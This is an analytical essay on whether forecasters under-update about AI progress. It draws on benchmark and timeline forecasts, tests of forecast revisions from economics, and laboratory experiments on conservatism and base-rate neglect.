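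Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also describes having found some arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. If those arguments had been right, METR's 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, and at that rate it would have taken about eight more months to reach eight hours. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, six months after GPT-5, was about 12 hours.

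### Metaculus and the 2016 survey

Older forecasts also erred in both directions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 Metaculus questions about AI progress, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy published an analysis of whether the forecasts were biased in one direction.

Forecasts on numerical questions are probability distributions, so we can test them by finding the percentile at which each true value fell. If the forecasts are unbiased and their ranges are the right width, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If forecasters expect too little progress, the percentiles will cluster at the high end.

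Across all the questions, the percentiles were spread about evenly because errors on different subjects cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI ability. One set of computing questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers on a topic over six months depends partly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so they can't show whether forecasters kept underestimating benchmarks once the technology was famous.

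When the forecasts were too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. This suggests that the medians were too high and the ranges too narrow.

Metaculus has also scored its own AI forecasts on 152 resolved questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numerical. They were clearly better than chance but less accurate than the site's forecasts on other subjects. AI seems to have been hard to forecast, whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

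The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a comparison of these forecasts with what AI could do. It estimated that the researchers' answers implied about nine tasks would be feasible by then, and judged that ten were.

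The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if the researchers had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything one and a half times sooner. This suggests they had the overall speed of progress about right on these 32 tasks.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Someone who gave each of the 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. AI improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. They gave AI even odds of folding laundry as well as a human by 2022 and of writing good Python code by 2026. AI could write good Python code by February 2023, but still couldn't fold laundry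 as well as a human.

The scoring involved judgment. Rethink Priorities' 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15, and the author changed two verdicts after readers objected. One of the survey's longer-range answers also looks too cautious after this year's results in mathematics. The researchers gave a 10% chance that AI would prove and generate top mathematical theorems by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066.

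One reader who had been checking the same milestones thought the forecasts in the 2022 edition of the survey were much worse. Respondents had estimated that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them a few months later. The reader concluded that the 2016 group had been lucky. Luck is hard to rule out with one survey, since a single large advance can move a whole group of milestones at once.

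### Predictions by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have made some of the boldest forecasts, and some of these were too high. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2025 that may have been true of some teams inside AI companies, but not of software in general.

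In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on 6 September that the company had met it. OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the target, defined the term and did the measuring, so this is weaker evidence than a public benchmark.

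Other predictions are not due yet. According to *AI 2027*, by early 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, would arrive within five years. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

People who run AI companies have reasons to predict fast progress, including the need to raise money. They also know about models they haven't released. Both make their forecasts higher than other people's, and without a long list of dated predictions it's hard to say which matters more.

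### How many independent misses are there?

Ten forecasts that all turned out too low are weaker evidence of a habit if their errors share a cause. Suppose the medians were unbiased. If the errors were independent, all ten forecasts would be too low only once in 1,024 tries, but if one cause moved all ten results together, it would happen half the time.

Real cases lie somewhere between. If *n* errors are equally large on average and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as this many independent errors:

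effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten errors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 1.2.

The errors in the AI Digest survey are probably highly correlated because the same few models set most of the records, as with the persuasion tournament's questions. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld closely track those on the survey's three other benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying ability. But some of the survey's forecasts were too high and others too low, so the errors weren't perfectly correlated.

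Counting years gives a better idea of how much evidence there is, since each year brings new models. The forecasts in Steinhardt's contest were far too low for 2022. For 2023, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts were close, while Hypermind's were low again. AI Digest's respondents were fairly close for 2025, and the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026 were low, especially in mathematics. No group's forecasts were too high overall in any of the four years. This still suggests that benchmark forecasts tend to be low, but it amounts to about four pieces of evidence, and different people made the forecasts each time.

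### What benchmark forecasts leave out

The choice of questions also biases the record toward underestimates. Forecasting organisers and companies both like benchmarks, largely because they have numbers and clear rules. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench first when it announces a model, and some companies employ people to raise their scores on it. A forecaster who underestimates such a score may have been right about AI in general but wrong about how much effort companies would put into one test. On the Metaculus questions, forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for several other things.

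Companies also find it easiest to train models on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did much worse on problems that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

METR tested models' judgment more directly for its November 2026 update. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, and to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. But according to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

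In Naam's comparison, the benchmark-based estimate of the 80% time horizon for the best models in early September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes. That same week, OpenAI announced that its agents could do research tasks lasting a few days.

An agent may finish some tasks of several days and still fail more than one in five of the short ones that staff give it. Some of those failures may come from requests that nobody could fulfill, an objection that Naam discusses. Still, a 2025 forecast that AI would be unreliable at ordinary research work in late 2026 was more accurate than the benchmark scores suggest. However, revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, which suggests that customers found AI useful in practice.

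The *AI 2027* team has become less willing to rely on METR's time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate a company's programming, or whether any finite horizon would be. They added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

### An error in the LEAP panel's question

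Some forecasts can't count for or against anyone because the forecasters answered a different question from the one readers have in mind. One example is a widely quoted result from the LEAP panel. According to the first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress.

The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress up to then. The Effective Altruism Forum blogger titotal explained that this percentage could be very different from the probability of rapid progress, because a panellist might think rapid progress unlikely but expect many colleagues to call the progress rapid anyway.

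Suppose that a panellist thinks 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% will choose it if it isn't. If the panellist gives rapid progress a probability of *p*, the average share of the panel they should expect is:

0.85 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

With *p* at 23%, this comes to 35%. A panellist with these views who answers 23% believes the chance of rapid progress is a little under 5%, while one who misread the question and answered 23% believes it is 23%. You can't tell from the published average how panellists read the question, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread it.

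The scoring rule makes the question harder still. The institute scored answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average, 35%. Under absolute error, it would be the median, 20%, because progress probably won't be rapid, and in that case a fifth of the panel will choose rapid progress. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

The institute corrected the wording in its report. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, but there is no objective way to score a forecast of "rapid progress". They also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the problem with this question did not greatly affect the results. titotal accepted much of this and proposed asking panellists for both their own probability and their forecast of the vote.

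Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the "slow" scenario had household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, so panellists who expected less had no option to choose. Whether progress turns out to be rapid or slow, nobody will be able to use the 23% to show how badly the experts underestimated or overestimated it.

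## Do the revisions themselves show under-updating?

The best place to look for under-updating is a series of forecasts that one person made about the same event, because it shows how they changed their mind. Economists have tested such series for nearly forty years, mostly forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates.

### Why good forecasters can't predict their own revisions

The tests rest on a consequence of Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be today's probability that a hypothesis H is true, and let *e* stand for any result that tomorrow's evidence might give. After seeing *e*, the forecaster's probability should be p × P(e | H) / P(e). To find its expected value, weight each possible result by its own probability and add them up:

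Σ P(e) × [p × P(e | H) / P(e)] = p × Σ P(e | H) = p

The two P(e) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all possible results under H add to 1, so today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The forecaster who gave fast AI progress a 25% chance was waiting for a benchmark result. There was a 19% chance of a high score, which would raise the probability of fast progress to 67%, and an 81% chance of a lower score, which would cut it to 15%. The average of 67% and 15%, weighted by the chance of each score, is 25%.

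The property allows large revisions, and several in a row in the same direction. It rules out a revision whose direction the forecaster could have predicted. Someone who expects to be more impressed by AI next year should be more impressed now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied this argument to worry about AI risk.

Under-updating breaks the rule because it makes the direction of the next revision predictable, at least to an onlooker who has updated fully. Suppose the forecaster moves only to 40% after the high score, while the onlooker moves to 67%. Before a second test of the same kind, the forecaster gives another high score a 25% chance and the onlooker gives it 36%. Even if the forecaster updates perfectly on the second result, the onlooker expects the forecaster's 40% to rise to 46% on average.

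A series can also drift when nobody has made a mistake. The expected value is an average over every world the forecaster thinks possible, including those where progress is slow. If progress is in fact fast, the test gives a high score half the time, and a faultless forecaster who starts at 25% will be at 41% on average after one result. All AI forecasters live in the same world, so if progress is fast, most careful forecasters will revise upwards together.

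### Comparing errors with revisions

In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If each forecast uses all the information in earlier ones, its revisions should be uncorrelated with past revisions. In 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive, so one upward revision tended to follow another. The test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so it is useful for AI forecasts, many of which concern events that may be decades away.

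Where the outcome is known, a regression can also measure how much of the news the forecaster missed:

outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + random error

If β is zero, the revision does not predict the error that follows. A positive β means that when forecasters revise upwards, the outcome tends to be higher still, so they revised too little. A negative β means they revised too much.

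Here is an invented series, in which one forecaster predicts five benchmark scores in January and again in June:

| Benchmark | January forecast | June forecast | Revision | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 56 | −4 | 55 | −1 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 39 | −1 |
| C | 50 | 52 | +2 | 53 | +1 |
| D | 30 | 34 | +4 | 35 | +1 |
| E | 45 | 53 | +8 | 58 | +5 |

The best-fitting line through the revisions and errors has a slope β of 0.5 and a constant *c* of 0. For every point the forecaster moved, the outcome was on average half a point further in the same direction. The revisions should have been one and a half times as large, so the forecaster took in two thirds of the news. In general, a forecaster who takes in a share *G* of the news has a β of (1 − G) / G.

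If every outcome had been 10 points higher, the constant would be 10 and the slope would still be 0.5. The regression can therefore separate a bias in level from under-updating, but only because the revisions differ. If the forecaster had gone up by 4 points on every benchmark and ended up 2 points too low each time, either a slope of 0.5 or a constant of 2 would explain the errors. Much of the record on AI looks like this, with revisions and errors mostly in the same direction.

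### Why an average can lag when its members don't

Economists often have only a group's average forecast. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2010) ran the regression on US professional forecasters' average inflation forecast from 1969 to 2010. The slope was 1.23, which implies that each revision of the average reflected a little under half of the news.

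That doesn't mean individual forecasters were slow to change their minds. Suppose five people all forecast a score of 50, and then news arrives that justifies 60. Two see it and move to 60, while the other three haven't heard yet. The average moves to 54 and will keep rising as the news spreads, so its next revision is predictable even though everyone has responded correctly to what they know. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same thing happens if everyone gets the news at once but each person gets a different, imprecise version of it, because each is then right to give it only partial weight.

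The average can lag even when individuals overreact. If the two who saw the news jump to 65, the average is 56, still short of 60. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this combination among 22 series of US forecasts, including output, prices, unemployment and interest rates. The slope was positive for the average forecast in 17 of the series and negative for individual forecasters in 14. In the model that best accounted for the results, individuals reacted to news about 50% more strongly than they should.

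There are exceptions. Individuals underreacted on unemployment and short-term interest rates, and Bordalo and colleagues couldn't fully account for this.

Their results on long-term interest rates may be the closest parallel to AI. From 1992 to 2016, forecasts of the ten-year US government bond rate were too high by about half a percentage point on average, probably because rates kept falling and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. Yet their revisions showed no underreaction to news, since the slope was almost exactly zero for the average forecast and slightly negative for individual forecasters. AI forecasters could be doing the same, updating properly on each new model but then assuming that the next year will bring less progress.

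Two other things can bias the slope. Pooling people with lasting differences in outlook makes them seem to underreact. In AI, a persistent sceptic will tend to revise upwards and still be too low, so including sceptics raises the slope. Careless answers lower it, because an accidentally high figure increases the revision and reduces the error, which looks like overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing revisions at one forecast horizon with errors at another, and still found that individuals overreacted.

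A forecaster who knows the right answer but would lose reputation by changing their story will also revise in small steps, which produces the same regression result as slow learning. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubted that reputation explained their result, because they found similar patterns among consumers and in expectations inferred from financial markets, where nobody has a published story to defend. AI commentators do have published views that their readers remember, so reputation may explain more of their under-updating.

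Forecasters can also update quickly. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found no important lag in professional forecasts after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which nobody could overlook.

### Counting the movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that needs only a person's stated probabilities. Uncertainty is π × (1 − π), where π is the probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in π. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People move too much if they keep changing their minds without becoming more certain, and too little if they become certain with hardly any movement.

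Tossing two fair coins illustrates this. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

The test can detect errors the regression might miss, because it doesn't require one revision to predict the next. It also distinguishes two groups of errors. Beliefs move too much if people overreact to evidence or neglect what they knew before, and too little if they underreact or cling to their first opinion.

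Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others. If people habitually under-update on AI, the habit doesn't seem to come from how they forecast in general.

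### What the AI forecasts show

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has the cleanest data because it asked the same people the same question twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. The question was how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

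Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger rise closed about half of the gap between the two groups. The public moved by 0.07.

The panel's average answer rose, but participants who changed their answers by more than a level were not clearly more likely to go up than down. About three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a level and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than a level. If everyone who moved by more than a level had chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen more than one time in five.

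Nobody can say whether a fifth of a level was too small a revision for nine months of news. The outcome won't be known until 2040, and each person has revised only once, so there is no earlier revision to compare it with. The institute also asked panellists, for the first time, when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Among those who expect it this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Changes in these dates can be tracked only if the question is asked again.

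The surveys of AI researchers go back further. They ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%:

- 2016 survey: 2061
- 2022 survey: 2060
- 2023 survey: 2047

The forecast date moved by one year in six years and then by 13 years in one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys and, like the 2001 attacks, was hard to overlook. Some of the 13-year shift may reflect news from before 2022 that respondents took in late, which would be under-updating. But the figures would also fit respondents who had reacted sensibly to slow progress and then saw something astonishing.

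The 2023 survey polled a different group, however, drawn from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that the wider range made little difference. The wording of the question mattered more. Respondents who named a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Both surveys weight the two versions equally, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 is probably real, but the dates themselves are uncertain.

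Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve open mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median was about 2054. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but there is no sign that the date was getting closer, and AI solved one of the problems 21 months after the second survey.

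### Individuals who changed direction

Some individuals have published longer series of forecasts than the surveys have. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes a table of the median dates that two project members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have given for AI that can match leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The table also gives approximate figures for April 2026, when both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

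| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
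| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess based on his having once given a 30% chance by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may not be the same event.

Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total. Lifland made one of those revisions in July 2022, after the results of Steinhardt's forecasting contest, and wrote of having badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Before that, Lifland had discounted short timelines, reasoning that people who go into AI safety are selected for believing in them. If the series had stopped in April 2025, it would have looked like a clear case of under-updating.

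Both medians then moved later. Kokotajlo's began moving in February 2025, because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. Lifland's followed in July, partly because of corrections to their forecasting model. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, the year the authors had earlier considered most likely, with a later median.

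The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the direction again. It forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon, from five and a half months to four (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

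In the summer their dates moved slightly earlier again, but by then the AI Futures Project had decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That changes the question, so this revision can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

If we leave it out and ignore dates when nothing changed, Kokotajlo's median had moved nine times by April 2026 and switched direction twice. If the direction of each revision were a coin toss, two or fewer switches would occur about 14% of the time. Lifland's median had moved eight times and also switched twice, which would happen about 23% of the time. Both series have slightly longer runs than chance would usually produce, but the two forecasters work together and react to the same news, so their series aren't independent evidence.

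Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, forecasts a probability for a fixed date, which is easier to test. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. In August, after GPT-5 was released, Greenblatt lowered this to about 15%, and lowered the chance for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. One reader asked whether that was updating too much on a single model release.

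By March 2026 Greenblatt had gone back up to about 26%. Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both performed well above expectations. Some large jumps are bound to happen, so those two models alone would not have meant much, but Opus 4.6 exceeded expectations again. Greenblatt had also assumed that AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked more like 20 times as long.

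Greenblatt revised towards slower progress in August 2025, then found progress faster than expected. If he only ever under-updated, the later evidence should have pointed to even slower progress. The AI Futures Project also revised towards slower progress, then reported in April 2026 that AI coding had advanced faster than it expected in the previous three to five months. In the regression, a revision and an error with opposite signs count towards overreaction. These forecasters, who follow AI very closely, may have given the disappointments of 2025 too much weight.

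Greenblatt also describes these numbers as unstable, and had moved moderately towards longer timelines within a week just from thinking more. Some of the back and forth is therefore probably noise rather than a response to evidence.

Two other well-known positions have too few dates to form a series. On 13 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind, largely because of AI's advances in mathematics. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Someone whose median stays at 2040 may still be responding to the evidence, because the wait they expect gets shorter each year. If the yearly chance of an event never changed, its median date would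 move back a year for every year it failed to happen.

### How much data a test would need

So far the group forecasts have moved in one direction, towards larger effects and earlier dates, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt have each reversed direction. Bordalo and colleagues found a similar pattern in economic forecasts, where the average forecast lags and individual forecasters overshoot. The similarity is suggestive, but the AI forecast series are much too short to establish that the same pattern holds.

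Coibion and Gorodnichenko had about 160 quarters of inflation forecasts, and their estimate of 1.23 still had a standard error of 0.50. With nine revisions and equally noisy data, the standard error would be about four times as large, roughly 2, which is too imprecise to distinguish strong underreaction from none. Human-level AI also hasn't arrived yet, so nobody can calculate the forecast errors used in the regression.

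Augenblick and Rabin advise using the movement test only when the squared changes in probability add up to at least 3. The squares of Greenblatt's two revisions add up to about 0.02, so the test would need around 136 histories like that one. The test can't be used on expected dates at all, because they have no fixed limits, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values without such limits, there are circumstances in which a Bayesian would be likely to produce it.

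Questions that resolve within months would avoid most of these problems. If LEAP asked the same people every quarter to forecast a year-end benchmark score, each person would provide three revisions a year, and the outcome would be known at the end of it. The questions would also have to include quantities that sometimes fall short of forecasts, because if every revision goes up and every outcome is higher still, the regression can't separate under-updating from a forecast that started too low.

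## What do experiments on conservatism show, and do they carry over to AI?

The AI forecasts can't settle whether people revise too little, because nobody knows how much each new result should have changed the forecasts. In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter sets the odds in advance and so knows how much people should revise. The psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such experiments in the early 1960s and found that people revised too little, which they called conservatism.

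### The bags of poker chips

Edwards illustrated the task with two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, eight red and four blue. Edwards reported that most people put the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag at about 70% or 80%.

A red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is mostly red, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as probable, so each blue chip cancels one red chip. That leaves four red chips:

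likelihood ratio = (7/3)^(8 − 4) = 29.6

The two bags were equally likely at the start, so the posterior odds are also 29.6 to 1, a probability of 97%.

Someone who answers 70% has used only a quarter of the evidence, even though 70% is a little under half of the way from 50% to 97%. This is because separate pieces of evidence add up in log odds, not in percentages. On that scale, the person has moved ln(7/3) = 0.85, while the evidence supports a move of ln(29.6) = 3.39. An answer of 70% would be right for someone who had seen a single red chip. Someone who says 80% has used about 41% of the evidence.

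*Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) reports a version in which five students watched 20 chips drawn from a bag one at a time and gave a new probability after each. They did this 24 times. They said 80% to 90% even when the correct probability was above 99.9%. With 70–30 bags, four of the five answered as if the mix were somewhere between 50–50 and 56–44. In Edwards's example, someone who believed the bags were 55–45 would be right to answer 69%.

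### What made the effect larger or smaller

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found in one of three experiments that people were less conservative when each chip was weaker evidence. The 1965 report had already found that people's estimates were usually too extreme when the information was almost worthless.

Phillips and Edwards also paid some people according to how accurate their probabilities were, which helped them learn. A logarithmic payment rule produced less conservatism than a quadratic one. A linear rule brought the estimates closest to Bayes' theorem but also made many of them too high, probably because it pays people most for claiming to be certain.

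The effect of the amount of evidence is less clear. Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism stayed constant as more chips came out. But Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of the whole field, found nine papers that varied the size of the sample and let readers see the effect, and in all nine people used a smaller share of the evidence when the sample was larger. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed this most starkly. They described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third, and asked which deck a sample had come from:

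| Sample | Correct probability of the mostly-*a* deck | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 80% | 68% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 94% | 70% |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 99.9999% | 70% |

The typical person seems to have answered with the proportion of *a* cards and ignored the number of cards. In other experiments, the number of cards had some influence, but much less than it should have.

Benjamin pooled 16 papers in which people saw a whole sample at once. On average, their log odds moved 20% as far as Bayes' rule implies, or 38% when the experimenter paid for accuracy. In eight papers where people updated step by step, the average was 53%. When people saw a single chip or card, it was 70%, or 86% with payment. So people are only mildly conservative about one observation, and much more conservative about a large sample seen all at once.

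These averages also hide large differences between people. Coutts (2017), *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, asked 326 people for the probability of events such as the outcome of a dice roll or their own performance on a quiz, then gave them three signals that were each true two thirds of the time. People updated too little on average, but only because many didn't change their answers at all. The final probabilities were still fairly close to the correct ones. In several similar experiments, between a third and a half of people didn't change their answer after a given signal, although in some of these, those who did change it also changed it too little.

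*Signal perception and belief updating* (Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people respond differently to evidence that agrees with what they already think. In the experiment, 157 students in Rotterdam bet on the proportion of brown on a two-coloured wheel, before and after seeing it spin. They behaved as if they had missed 65% of the spins and, of the contrary ones they noticed, had misread 17% as supporting their view. On those figures, 100 pieces of supporting evidence would shift their beliefs as much as 35 should, and 100 pieces of contrary evidence only as much as 23 should.

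### Why people might be conservative

In the 1968 essay *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards 2013, online edition), Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as they should after one. Edwards thought the main problem was that people understand what each observation means by itself but can't combine several. In some experiments that supported this view, people chose their own likelihoods and still underused them. But Benjamin points out that people may have been unsure of those likelihoods, in which case they were right not to rely on them fully.

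Sommer and Hemmer (2024) tested conservatism with jars of marbles in *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating*. People were less conservative when they judged marbles one at a time than when they saw all 12 together. Sommer and Hemmer suspect that people respond to one observation through a quick, unconscious process that comes close to Bayes' theorem, while judging a whole sample takes deliberate reasoning, which people do worse.

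A second possibility is that people misjudge how likely each bag is to produce a given sample. In a 1968 experiment, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students to solve the usual problems and then to estimate how often each bag would yield each possible sample. The students thought lopsided samples were much more common than they are. When the experimenters put these mistaken estimates into Bayes' theorem, the results matched the students' answers almost exactly. On this account, people reason well from wrong estimates, but that can't be the full explanation. People are somewhat conservative even about one chip, and somebody who knows that 70% of the chips are red presumably knows that one chip has a 70% chance of being red.

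The third explanation is that people don't like to state probabilities near 0% or 100%. Edwards's 1965 report includes a test with 15 students. Five gave their probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, five stated odds aloud, and five moved a pointer along a logarithmic scale of odds, which has no upper limit to avoid. The students with washers each used between 15% and 31% of the evidence. The groups that gave odds used 31% and 35%, so giving odds helped, but most of the under-updating remained.

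In 1992, Griffin and Tversky found stronger evidence against explaining conservatism only by a dislike of extreme numbers. They asked people about samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9, and 10 out of 17. Each sample has three more chips of one colour than of the other, so the correct answer is the same for all four. If people only disliked extreme numbers, they would give the same cautious answer each time, but they were less confident when the sample was larger. Benjamin thinks there is evidence for all three explanations and that nobody has measured how much each contributes.

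### Base-rate neglect

Kahneman later recalled doubting the idea of conservatism when Tversky lectured on it in the late 1960s, because people seemed to jump to conclusions in everyday life. Kahneman and Tversky's own experiments soon showed people doing this.

In one experiment, people read a description of Jack, who is careful and conservative and enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and a second group that it came from a set of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. However strong the evidence in the description was, the second group's odds that Jack was an engineer should have been 5.4 times the first group's. Averaged over five such descriptions, the first group's probability was 50% and the second's was 55%, so their odds differed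 by a factor of only 1.2.

In another problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41%:

(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.41

When Maya Bar-Hillel gave this problem to high-school graduates, the most common answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. Only about one in ten came close to the correct answer, 41%.

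Conservatism and base-rate neglect seem to contradict each other, but a person can make both errors at once. Economists describe this with two exponents:

stated odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

If *c* is below 1, the person underuses the new evidence, and if *d* is below 1, they underuse their prior beliefs. Bayes' theorem sets both to 1. In Benjamin's pooled estimates, *d* is 0.60 for evidence shown all at once and 0.88 for evidence shown step by step, so people usually underuse both the new evidence and their prior beliefs.

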